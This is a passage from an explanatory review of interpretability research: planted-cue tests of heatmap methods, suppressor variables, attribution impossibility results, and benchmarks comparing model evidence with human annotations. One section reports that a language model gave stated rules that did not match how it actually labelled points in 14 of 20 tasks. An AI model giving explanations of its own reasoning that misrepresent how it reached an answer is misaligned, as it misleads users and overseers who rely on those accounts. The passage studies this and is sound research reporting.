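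More data of the same kind does not always help. Steging and colleagues also repeated a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon about an invented welfare benefit with six eligibility conditions. With 50,000 training cases, the networks reached 99.8% on the ordinary test, but only 60 to 67% on cases where the applicant's age and sex, or the distance to a hospital, decided the answer. Most ineligible applicants in the training data failed several conditions at once, so a network could reject them without learning all six. The researchers then changed the training data so that every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. After training on the same number of these cases, the simplest network scored 98.5% on the age-and-sex cases and 97.2% on the distance cases.

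### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A much larger network can have a similar gap. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

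The simulator followed Newton's law, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to output this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. The search found the correct law every time when it was applied to a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

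The comparison program had an easier task because it started with the right quantities. The extra training also tests what the model can carry over to a new task, which is not quite the same as testing how it predicts orbits. Predicting orbits doesn't require knowing the forces, since Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained why they have that shape.

A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests that such models keep only enough of the position to do their training task. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and each network's preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one.

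*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of those positions the network received. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's internal values, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

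| Positions visible to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two positions seems to work out forces, as Newton would, while one given 100 seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler would. This evidence is only suggestive, because being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. The networks that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who chose by accuracy would therefore pick the network that represents force less precisely. That is a good choice for one planet orbiting a fixed sun, but it would be a bad one if another star passed by and pulled the planet off its ellipse.

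### Rules that a language model states

Researchers can also compare the rule a language model states with the rule that generated the data. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twenty small classification tasks, each with 60 labelled points on a plane, arranged in a pattern such as a spiral, a checkerboard or two circles. The model had to label the other positions on a grid and state the rule it had used, without running code. The researchers then drew the boundary that the stated rule implied.

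In 6 of the 20 tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the pattern. In 4, the predictions largely matched but the rule did not, and in the other 10 neither did. The model therefore gave a wrong rule in 14 tasks overall, but in only 4 of the 10 tasks where it predicted well. These numbers are small, and the researchers judged the matches by eye.

The model's predictions looked like those of a different method, a nearest-neighbour program, which copies the label of the closest known point and has no general rule to state. The two agreed on 91% of grid positions across the twenty tasks. Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim that the model works this way internally, and they warn against treating its explanations as evidence of the computation it performed.

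### Whether heatmaps find a planted cue

If a model's own account is unreliable, an engineer might turn to an attribution map. To test these maps, researchers need models that are certain to rely on a particular cue, which is hard to arrange. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier collection of dog and bird pictures with planted backgrounds. A model could reach high accuracy using either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which one a correct map should mark.

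They solved this by assigning labels at random to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing about the bird predicted the label. They then altered a region of every photograph with a positive label, for example by blurring it or adding a watermark. A model that doesn't use the alteration would be right about half the time, so one that scores 95% must be using it.

Of the 100 trained models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct heatmap for these models would put nearly all its score inside the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of the score inside it on average, compared with 40% for an arbitrary heatmap. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was missing, although the models based every negative answer on a missing watermark.

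Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They again assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The models scored over 97%, which they could do only by using the articles. A network's attention weights set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, and many people treat them as a measure of importance. In this test, the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone were much better at identifying the articles, and nearly all of them did so almost perfectly. But when the researchers made the articles in half of each review meaningless, these models sometimes selected the meaningless ones too.

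Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, applied the test to chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and added an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The artefact was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanting edge. The test images contained it in the same proportion, so the classifiers' scores rose as the artefact became more common and were almost perfect at 100%.

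The researchers then chose images in which adding the artefact reversed the prediction, and measured how much of it fell within the top tenth of pixels on the heatmap. They compared six methods:

- Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels or in the network's internal values.
- LIME and SHAP hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.
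- Gifsplanation generates a version of the image that would get the opposite answer.
- Attri-Net is a classifier that bases its prediction on its own heatmaps.

SHAP and Attri-Net performed best. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but less good at finding the bright lines, probably because it scores the image in patches. The gradient methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not it was useful for classification in the training data.

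### Cues that nobody suspects

Those scores depend on the researchers knowing where the cue is. An engineer who has never thought about hospital tags doesn't know to check for them, and may only look at heatmaps for images without a tag. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests that situation.

The researchers planted a cue (a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if every cue they tried did this to fewer than 10%. They then compared heatmaps from both kinds of model on a similarity scale, regarding 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high.

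For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty models' heatmaps highlighted the tag. Their similarity to a map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But the sound models' heatmaps for tagged images scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though those models ignored the tag, so a user could easily reject a good model on this evidence.

On images without a tag, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same maps for faulty and sound models (0.75). The maps from the other three methods differed more, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods fail to reveal an unknown cue. That seems right in practice, because a user would notice the difference only by comparing with a sound model, and a map of an image with no tag can't highlight one. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

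The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They warned some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
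|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less keen on the faulty model, but the only group that rejected it had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names, so someone has to think of tags before they can get a score for "tag".

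*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. The chest X-ray results also suggest that the choice of method matters, since SHAP did well there, while Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient-based heatmaps. But even a good heatmap of a tagged image helps only if someone looks at it and realises that the tag shouldn't matter.

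### Inputs that help without being evidence

Better methods would not remove every difficulty, because a sound model can properly use an input that has no connection with the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose the label s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model receives two measurements:

x₁ = s + n  
x₂ = n

Here n is zero-mean noise, independent of s. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of a spot in a photograph and x₂ the brightness of the background, which depends only on the lighting. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which equals s.

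When n is 5, the measurements are 6 and 5 if s is +1, and 4 and 5 if s is −1. The background is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used on its own to predict the label. Yet the model gives it a weight of −1, as large as the weight on x₁, and this improves the prediction. If n has a variance of 4, the best linear predictor that uses only x₁ leaves 80% of the variation in the label unexplained.

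An explanation that gives x₂ a large score is faithful, since changing the background would change the output. But people tend to take a high score to mean that the feature is linked to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as this statistical link and finds that many popular methods perform poorly by that standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the scores mathematically and shows that several methods give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever it is correlated with another input. Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't generally fix this, since the suppressor's weight can be as large as the other feature's, as it is in the example.

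One remedy for a linear model is to report each input's covariance with the model's output. This covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the suppressor disappears from the explanation. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to more complex models by applying it to a linear approximation around a single data point. The method produced fewer false attributions than competing methods on a benchmark with known answers.

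With this remedy, the explanation no longer shows that the model depends on the background. Predicting what would happen if the background changed requires the original weights, so we cannot answer both questions with a single score per input. A model may also need the background to correct for the lighting, which complicates any test that counts heat outside the object as a wrong reason.

### What an attribution score cannot settle

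A second limit concerns what users can infer about the model itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

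The theorem considers a user who sees only the scores and wants to decide between two ways the model might respond when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. For example, the output might stay constant or it might rise. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and some of the baseline lies more than δ away from the input.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the input and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

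Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all models of the first kind, and sensitivity the lowest chance over all models of the second kind. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 0 and the baseline a single point at 2. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at f(0) − f(2). A model that outputs 0 everywhere ignores the feature and gets a score of zero. A model whose output rises from 0 at the input to 1 halfway to the baseline, then falls back to 0 at the baseline, also gets zero, even though it responds to the feature. The score depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, and that behaviour can be chosen to cancel out anything that happens near the input.

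This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but a user might still do well on the models that training produces. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets and tested whether the scores showed which features the output was sensitive to, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

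SHAP's success with hospital tags is consistent with this. The image experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, whereas Sun and colleagues asked about the presence or absence of a whole tag. The first assumption also fails if the change reaches the baseline. In the one-feature example, the score is exactly how much the output would differ if the feature moved from 2 to 0.

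Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Removing the source tag from a horse photograph was a simple version of this approach, which works only for features someone has thought to alter.

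### From planted faults to natural ones

Planting a cue in the training data lets researchers identify why a model succeeds with a certainty that natural photographs can't offer. If they assign labels at random and add a watermark to one class, they know that a model that succeeds is using the watermark. If they compare models that differ only in whether the training data contain the cue, they can trace a change in behaviour to it.

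The same control makes these experiments useless for estimating how common such faults are. Zhou and colleagues gave their models nothing else to learn from, and Adebayo and colleagues selected models because they were faulty. A natural cue is usually weaker than an artificial one, overlaps with real evidence and may have no clear outline.

The reliability of a warning from an explanation method also depends on how common faulty models are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method flags 80% of faulty models and 20% of sound ones. If half of all models are faulty, 80% of the flagged models are faulty. If only 5% of all models are faulty, 17% of the flagged ones are. Planted data can supply the rates at which a method flags faulty and sound models, at least for cues like the planted ones, and Zhou and colleagues recommend such a trial before anyone relies on a method. The share of faulty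 models has to come from models trained on natural data.

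## Comparing the evidence image models use with human annotations

Researchers compare the evidence used by models trained on natural photographs with human annotations, because the photographs don't come with a record of which pixels should determine their labels. The annotations are words, clicks or outlines that stand for what a person would point to.

### Picking a reason from a list

*Doubly Right Object Recognition* (Mao, Teotia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that scores a model on a written reason as well as a category. The researchers first asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which visual features distinguish each category in a photo. For "bird", it listed feathers, a beak, two legs and two wings. Because a photo may not show every feature, the researchers searched Google Images for each category paired with each of its features. They took the top 50 results and removed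 duplicates and errors, which left pictures with one category and one rationale each.

They did this for the categories of six existing datasets. CIFAR-10+, built from CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animal and vehicle, has 63 rationales and 2,201 pictures. ImageNet+, built from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, has 5,810 rationales and 271,016 pictures. Twenty people looked at 200 random pictures and on average judged 86.2% of the labels correct. Some of GPT-3's rationales, such as "found in ancient civilizations such as Egypt", describe things a picture can't show.

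To test a model, the researchers combined every category with every rationale in sentences such as "This is a photo of a frog because there is webbed feet". They then selected the five sentences whose embeddings (the lists of numbers the model produces for text and images) were closest to the picture's. They took the most common category among the five as the model's answer, and counted the rationale as correct if the picture's own rationale appeared in any of the five.

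The table gives the results for five versions of CLIP, ordered roughly from least to most capable. RR means the category and rationale were both right, and RW means only the category was right.

| CLIP version | CIFAR-10+ RR | CIFAR-10+ RW | ImageNet+ RR | ImageNet+ RW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.65% | 50.85% | 0.61% | 40.42% |
| ResNet-101 | 30.41% | 50.61% | 0.65% | 42.74% |
| B/32 | 36.98% | 46.71% | 0.68% | 42.69% |
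| B/16 | 35.28% | 49.63% | 0.63% | 46.73% |
| L/14 | 42.57% | 44.52% | 0.72% | 50.00% |

On ImageNet+, the largest version named the right category 9.7 percentage points more often than the smallest, and nearly all of that gain was in RW (right category, wrong rationale). The share of right categories that came with the right rationale hardly changed, at 1.5% for the smallest version and 1.4% for the largest, so the gain in RW does not show that bigger models are right for worse reasons. On CIFAR-10+, that share rose from 38% to 49%.

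The test's format explains much of the difference between the two collections. CIFAR-10+ has 630 possible sentences, while ImageNet+ has 5.81 million. A model that always knew the category and drew five different rationales at random from the full list would include the right one 7.9% of the time on CIFAR-10+ and 0.09% of the time on ImageNet+. The largest CLIP did about 6 times better than chance on CIFAR-10+ and about 16 times better on ImageNet+, so relative to chance it did better on ImageNet+, despite its much lower score there. The list also contains near-duplicates, such as "lush, green vegetation" and "lush vegetation", and a model that picks the wrong one of a pair gets no credit.

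The format is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-3 supplied about six rationales per category, so a program that knew the category and looked up five of its rationales would usually include the right one. CLIP often failed to make even this link between a category's name and its rationales. For example, it matched one picture with a castle "because there is a wading bird". But the lookup program would score very well without checking the picture for any of the features, so a high score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a model had checked for them.

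Another odd result on ImageNet+ is that when the largest CLIP got the category wrong, its five sentences contained the right rationale 8.8% of the time, about six times as often as when it got the category right. This is probably because only the five closest sentences count. If they all mention the true rationale but name different animals, the vote on the category can easily go wrong.

The rationale in this test is a sentence that matches the picture. The test does not check whether webbed feet influenced the choice of "frog". Mao and colleagues also trained an add-on, the "why prompt", to raise these scores. Most later work on double correctness in image models replaced the sentences with regions of the image. For first-person video, for example, Wang and colleagues define the right evidence as the object the person is handling, reasoning that hands look much the same whether someone is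 cutting or washing.

### Where a model attends when it reads a word

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) tests multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,000 images with 31,433 masks. Each mask marks the pixels that support one concept. Besides objects, the concepts include ones like "red", "wooden" and "sitting", for which an outline of the object cannot show whether a model used the right evidence.

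The researchers collected 21,352 candidate concepts from existing datasets. They used three language models to check whether each was a proper term, visible in a photograph, indivisible, and neither too broad nor too specific. They kept those that at least two models accepted, which removed entries such as "important", "red striped shirt" and "2012 Honda Civic". After a final clean-up, 3,011 concepts remained. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to search the images for visible concepts that the existing labels had missed, and chose the 1,000 images with the most concepts, so VIGOR's scenes are unusually crowded.

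Existing datasets supplied 18,038 of the masks. For the other 13,395, several programs generated candidates. Some were segmentation tools, which outline whatever a phrase describes. Others produced heatmaps from CLIP or averaged the attention maps of several multimodal models. Three multimodal models, one of which had also supplied attention maps, then compared the candidates drawn over the image. Each picked the best one or rejected them all. A mask entered the benchmark if at least two of the three models picked it.

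All three models on this panel made the same decision in only 18.3% of cases, so the researchers required just two votes. Three people then rated 500 of the panel's decisions on a five-point scale, and 82.6% of their ratings were positive, 4.7% neutral and 12.7% negative. Approval was highest for objects (84.9%) and lowest for textures, materials and shapes (78.6%).

In the main test, each model receives an image and a caption that GPT-5.4 wrote to include all the annotated concepts. For the word "mirror", for example, the researchers record the attention between that word and each patch of the image, and compare the resulting map with the mask for the mirror. Pointing accuracy again depends only on the map's peak. Average precision here measures how well the map ranks pixels inside the mask above those outside it. A random map scores about 6% on both, roughly the share of the image that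 a typical mask covers.

Chen and colleagues tested 26 open models with 1 billion to 38 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The best average precision was 31.2 out of 100, and the best pointing accuracy was 38.7%. Size made little difference above the smallest models. In the leading family, InternVL3.5, average precision rose from 15.0 with 1 billion parameters to 28.8 with 2 billion, then was 31.2 with 14 billion and 30.0 with 38 billion.

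| Kind of concept | Masks | Average precision of a random map | Best model's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, edges and curves | 1,993 | 4.0 | 39.6 |
| Textures, materials and shapes | 1,214 | 1.9 | 19.3 |
| Objects and their parts | 23,863 | 5.0 | 36.9 |
| Actions and spatial relations | 4,363 | 17.7 | 34.2 |

Chen and colleagues describe textures, materials and shapes as the weakest group by average precision. But the best model scored about ten times as high as a random map on that group, and only about twice as high on actions and relations, whose masks are much larger. Actions and relations also did worse on another of their measurements, with the strongly attended area covering less than 5% of the mask. For "sitting", for example, a model might attend to one knee and ignore the chair.

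These scores would be worrying if attention showed what the models used, but it may not. The paper acknowledges that a model can attend to a region without using it, or use evidence that its attention doesn't fully capture. In the beer-review experiment with planted articles, attention barely highlighted the only words that could have decided the answer. Chen and colleagues chose attention over two other methods because it agreed best with the masks, which makes it the most plausible of the three but not necessarily the most faithful. Attention may also have had an advantage, because attention maps helped produce some of the masks, especially those for colours and edges.

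The choice of method also changes which models score best. With Grad-CAM, a gradient method, the best average precision falls to 19.9, achieved by a 2-billion-parameter model that ranks well below the leaders when attention is used. The leader on attention scores 17.1 with Grad-CAM. VIGOR's masks don't depend on the method, so researchers could use them to score a more faithful method if one became available. For now, the results hold for attention in open models. Only the companies that built the strongest closed models can run the same test on them, because it requires access to the models' internal values.

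The main test also measures only half of double correctness, because GPT-5.4 wrote the captions and the tested models only read them. In a second test, eight of the models described the images themselves. Their average precision rose from 27.9 to 38.8, probably because a model tends to mention things it can recognise easily. The correlation between caption quality and the quality of the visual evidence was 0.176. Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a better caption doesn't necessarily mean using better evidence. With only eight models, though, this correlation is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relation to a strong positive one.

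Average precision was more clearly related to hallucination, the tendency to describe things that aren't in the picture. Across 16 models, those with higher average precision also did better on hallucination benchmarks (a correlation of 0.70). This is some evidence that the attention scores measure something real, although better models might just do well on both.

### Whether accuracy brings more human-like evidence

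If accurate models generally used the evidence people use, developers could focus on accuracy and expect the models' reasons to improve too. Three groups have tested this on many networks. One found a strong positive relation between accuracy and agreement with human annotations, one found almost none, and one found a negative relation.

Jia, Frank and colleagues report the positive result in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. They trained seven well-known networks to identify bird species in one image collection and to determine whether photographs in another contained kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. The bird collection, CUB, covers 200 species and has a box around each bird. The kahikatea collection has 534 photographs in which experts marked the pixels showing the tree.

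The researchers computed heatmaps with four methods and scored each by the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region is hotter than a random pixel outside it. A map with no information scores 0.5. Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and this score ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 for birds and from 0.67 to 0.79 for trees, depending on the heatmap method.

Jia and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but only one of the eight values is statistically significant. With seven networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant. The bird result also depends on AlexNet, which was 49.5% accurate, about 12 points below the next-weakest network. Three of its four heatmap scores were close to chance. Without AlexNet, the correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.03, 0.13, −0.52 and 0.15.

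The tree result still holds without AlexNet, with correlations of about 0.7. However, the test set had only 108 photographs, so the most accurate network (98.1%) classified just six more correctly than the least accurate (92.6%). The heatmaps also scored poorly in absolute terms, between 0.47 and 0.63. Either the networks recognised kahikatea largely from something other than the marked pixels, or the heatmaps did not show what the networks were using.

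Following each network through training provides better support. Jia and colleagues measured accuracy and heatmap quality after each of 50 training rounds, for every combination of network, heatmap method and dataset. All 56 correlations between the two measures were positive, although they ranged from 0.21 to 0.97. As a network learns to tell birds apart, it apparently also learns to rely more on the part of the image that shows the bird.

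*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite trend among 84 networks trained on ImageNet. The human data came mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals parts of a picture until a partner, here a neural network, recognises the object. The parts that players choose most often, usually the face in pictures of animals, form a map of what people consider important. The researchers computed a gradient heatmap for each network, correlated it with the human map, and divided the result by the agreement between two groups of players. A score of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

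The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, was only 22% aligned, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than the average of all the human maps did. That average is roughly a bright patch in the middle of the picture, because people tend to photograph objects in the centre.

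A smaller set of 200 human maps, from a version of the game in which both players were people, showed the same trend, as did an experiment that didn't use heatmaps of the networks. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. They then gave the networks the same pictures. The network whose accuracy rose most like people's as more pixels became visible was again one that is only 63% accurate on ImageNet.

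A follow-up paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), reports that as networks become more accurate, their heatmaps at first agree more with ClickMe and then, past a certain accuracy, agree less. The researchers also tested how well the networks' internal values predict the activity of neurons in an area of monkeys' brains that responds to objects. On one benchmark, these predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and then got worse. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that was more accurate than people on a version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

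The neuron data matter because the heatmap trend alone could be misleading. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan found that transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, often have blocky gradient heatmaps that lower their scores. The researchers warn against using these scores to compare transformers with convolutional networks. Many recent networks are transformers, which could explain part of the decline. But ConvNeXt is convolutional and still scored low, and the comparison with neurons doesn't use heatmaps. The change in the networks therefore looks real, though its exact size is unknown.

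The cause of the decline in alignment is less certain. Linsley and colleagues report that the newer networks use background textures, overall image statistics and even labels in the picture. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that the networks have become better than people at the task and that they are exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. The decline is not inevitable, since both groups report that training with the human maps, a method they call harmonization, increases alignment. In the 2022 tests, it did so without reducing accuracy.

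Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found the weak correlation in *VISFIS*, where they trained many versions of one network to answer questions about the artificial CLEVR-XAI scenes, in which the relevant objects are known. They measured plausibility as the correlation between each object's importance to the model and its importance to the question. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and average plausibility was 0.14 ± 0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero.

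### How the three results fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears if alignment rises and then falls as accuracy increases, because the correlation then depends on which range of accuracies the researchers sampled. In a hypothetical example, five networks have accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% and alignment scores of 20, 30, 38, 30 and 20. The correlation is almost 1 among the first three networks, almost −1 among the last three, and exactly 0 across all five.

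The networks used by Jia and colleagues date from 2012 to 2017, and mostly fall in the range where alignment rises with accuracy. Their newest design, a DenseNet, was the best-aligned network in the 2022 study. Fel and colleagues included much newer and more accurate networks. Ying and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in how they were trained, and most of those they list have ordinary test accuracies between 71% and 73%. This narrow range makes it hard to detect a correlation between accuracy and plausibility. One training change reduced plausibility from 28.8 to 8.6 out of 100, while accuracy went from 71.4% to 71.3%.

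The studies also used different standards. On CUB, a heatmap scores well if it is anywhere inside the box around the bird, whereas the ClickMe maps give more weight to the parts that players found most helpful. A network that switched from relying on the head to relying on the wing could keep its CUB score but align less with ClickMe. Low alignment with ClickMe therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on the background, though some networks clearly do.

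Ying and colleagues found a further reason when they looked at about four million individual answers. They measured faithfulness by altering the input. If an explanation is faithful, the model should stay confident when given only the objects the explanation ranks highly, and lose confidence when those objects are removed. The researchers divided the answers into three groups by faithfulness and estimated how the chance of a correct answer changed with plausibility within each group.

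In the most faithful group, the chance of a correct answer was about 90% for the most plausible explanations possible and about 12.5% for the least plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility made essentially no difference. A model's average plausibility mixes all these cases, so it can be almost unrelated to accuracy even though plausible evidence goes with correct answers whenever the explanation is faithful. The other two studies didn't separate faithful heatmaps from unfaithful ones, so an unknown part of their correlations reflects the heatmap method.

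The two percentages are the ends of fitted curves, and Ying and colleagues note that the trend isn't necessarily causal. The setting also matters. The background in the artificial scenes carries no information, so a model that uses the wrong region has little other information except the wording of the question. In a natural photograph, the grass behind a cow is informative. If a model relied on the grass, a faithful explanation would be implausible, but the answer would usually still be right unless the cow was somewhere unusual, such as a beach. The most accurate ImageNet networks could likewise be relying on evidence that people wouldn't choose.

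Evidence can also remain good while accuracy falls. In the 2026 video study, Wang and colleagues examined pruning, which removes some of a network's weights so that it runs faster on a robot. They used four existing methods to prune 20 to 30% of the weights in the image-processing part of a model trained to recognise actions. Accuracy fell, as expected, but a high proportion of the remaining correct answers still had heatmaps on the right object. The number of wrong answers with the right evidence increased.

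Locating the right object is often not enough to recognise an action. "Cut" and "peel" can both describe what someone is doing to a carrot, so a model may locate the carrot and still predict the wrong verb. A heatmap that marks the carrot doesn't show what information the model extracted from that region.

### Comparing models with the same accuracy

Measures of evidence are easier to use when a developer has to choose between two equally accurate models. Bang and colleagues propose averaging a heatmap score over a dataset and reporting the average alongside accuracy. They call this average explanation alignment, and they use intersection over union and pointing accuracy as the scores.

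In one experiment, researchers trained three copies of a network to decide whether a person in a photograph is smiling. All three were 92 or 93% accurate. The table gives the share of test images in which the hottest pixel fell on each part of the face.

| Copy | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% |

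The copies had the same design and training data, but if the heatmaps are faithful, A uses the mouth, B uses the nose and the area around it, and C uses a mixture. Underspecified training can produce such differences, and they don't show up in accuracy. Bang and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects people to wear masks could choose a model that doesn't rely on the mouth. B would be a poor choice because a mask also covers the nose, but the developer at least learns that none of the three models uses the eyes much.

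The method can also reveal a problem without a list of suspected shortcuts. Bang and colleagues trained a model on photographs in which nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others had blond hair. The model was 93.6% accurate on a test set with a similar bias, but the hottest pixel never fell on the mouth. On balanced photographs, its accuracy was 66.2%. A developer who hadn't thought of hair colour would still have noticed that the mouth was missing from the evidence.

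The size of the score is harder to interpret. The comparison model, trained on balanced photographs, was about 92% accurate on both tests, but its hottest pixel was on the mouth in only 26.3% of images. It often highlighted cheeks and eyes, which also change when a person smiles. Without the biased model's score for comparison, a reader might have taken 26.3% as a sign that the model was faulty.

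Scores also depend on the heatmap method. Across 195 ImageNet models, intersection over union was between 0 and 0.2 with plain gradients and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so models have to be compared using the same method. The choice between intersection over union and pointing accuracy mattered less, since the two ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). Some models had high accuracy but low alignment, and others had the reverse.

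Jia and colleagues tried using evidence to choose between versions of the same network saved at different stages of training. They had only about 53 photographs for this, so accuracy alone was an unreliable guide. For six of the seven networks, some weighted combination of accuracy and heatmap quality led to a better choice, with gains of 0.25 to 0.9 percentage points on new photographs. These gains are slightly overstated, because they use the weighting that worked best for each network. Choosing by heatmap quality alone usually did worse than choosing by accuracy alone.

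The results so far are discouraging for developers who hope that models using better evidence will perform better when conditions change. Bang and colleagues found no correlation between a model's alignment on ImageNet and how well its features worked on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. They point out that those pictures usually show a single object, so a model may not need good evidence to classify them.

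Ying and colleagues tested the prediction more directly. They trained models on one mix of questions and tested them on another. They measured three signs of sound reasoning on questions from the original mix: whether a model still answered correctly given only the relevant objects, whether its answer stayed the same when irrelevant objects changed, and whether it became unsure when only irrelevant objects remained. These measures had correlations of 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02 with accuracy on the new mix. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863, and combining it with the three measures did not improve the prediction, which had a correlation of 0.852.

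Ying and colleagues therefore don't recommend these measures for predicting performance on shifted data. Their shift changed which questions were common but not how the scenes looked, so a model that relied on a misleading visual cue could have kept relying on it. A shift that removes the cue would be a fairer test of whether using the right evidence helps a model perform well on shifted data.

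## Medical imaging models tested outside the hospital that trained them

In external validation, researchers test a model on patients, scanners or hospitals that were absent from its training data, whereas internal validation uses held-out images from the same source as the training images. Testing at a new hospital can remove a misleading cue, because hospitals differ in their scanners, markers and habits. If performance falls, researchers have reason to look for a cue the model relied on, but the new patients may instead be older or less ill, or their doctors may have labelled the images by different rules.

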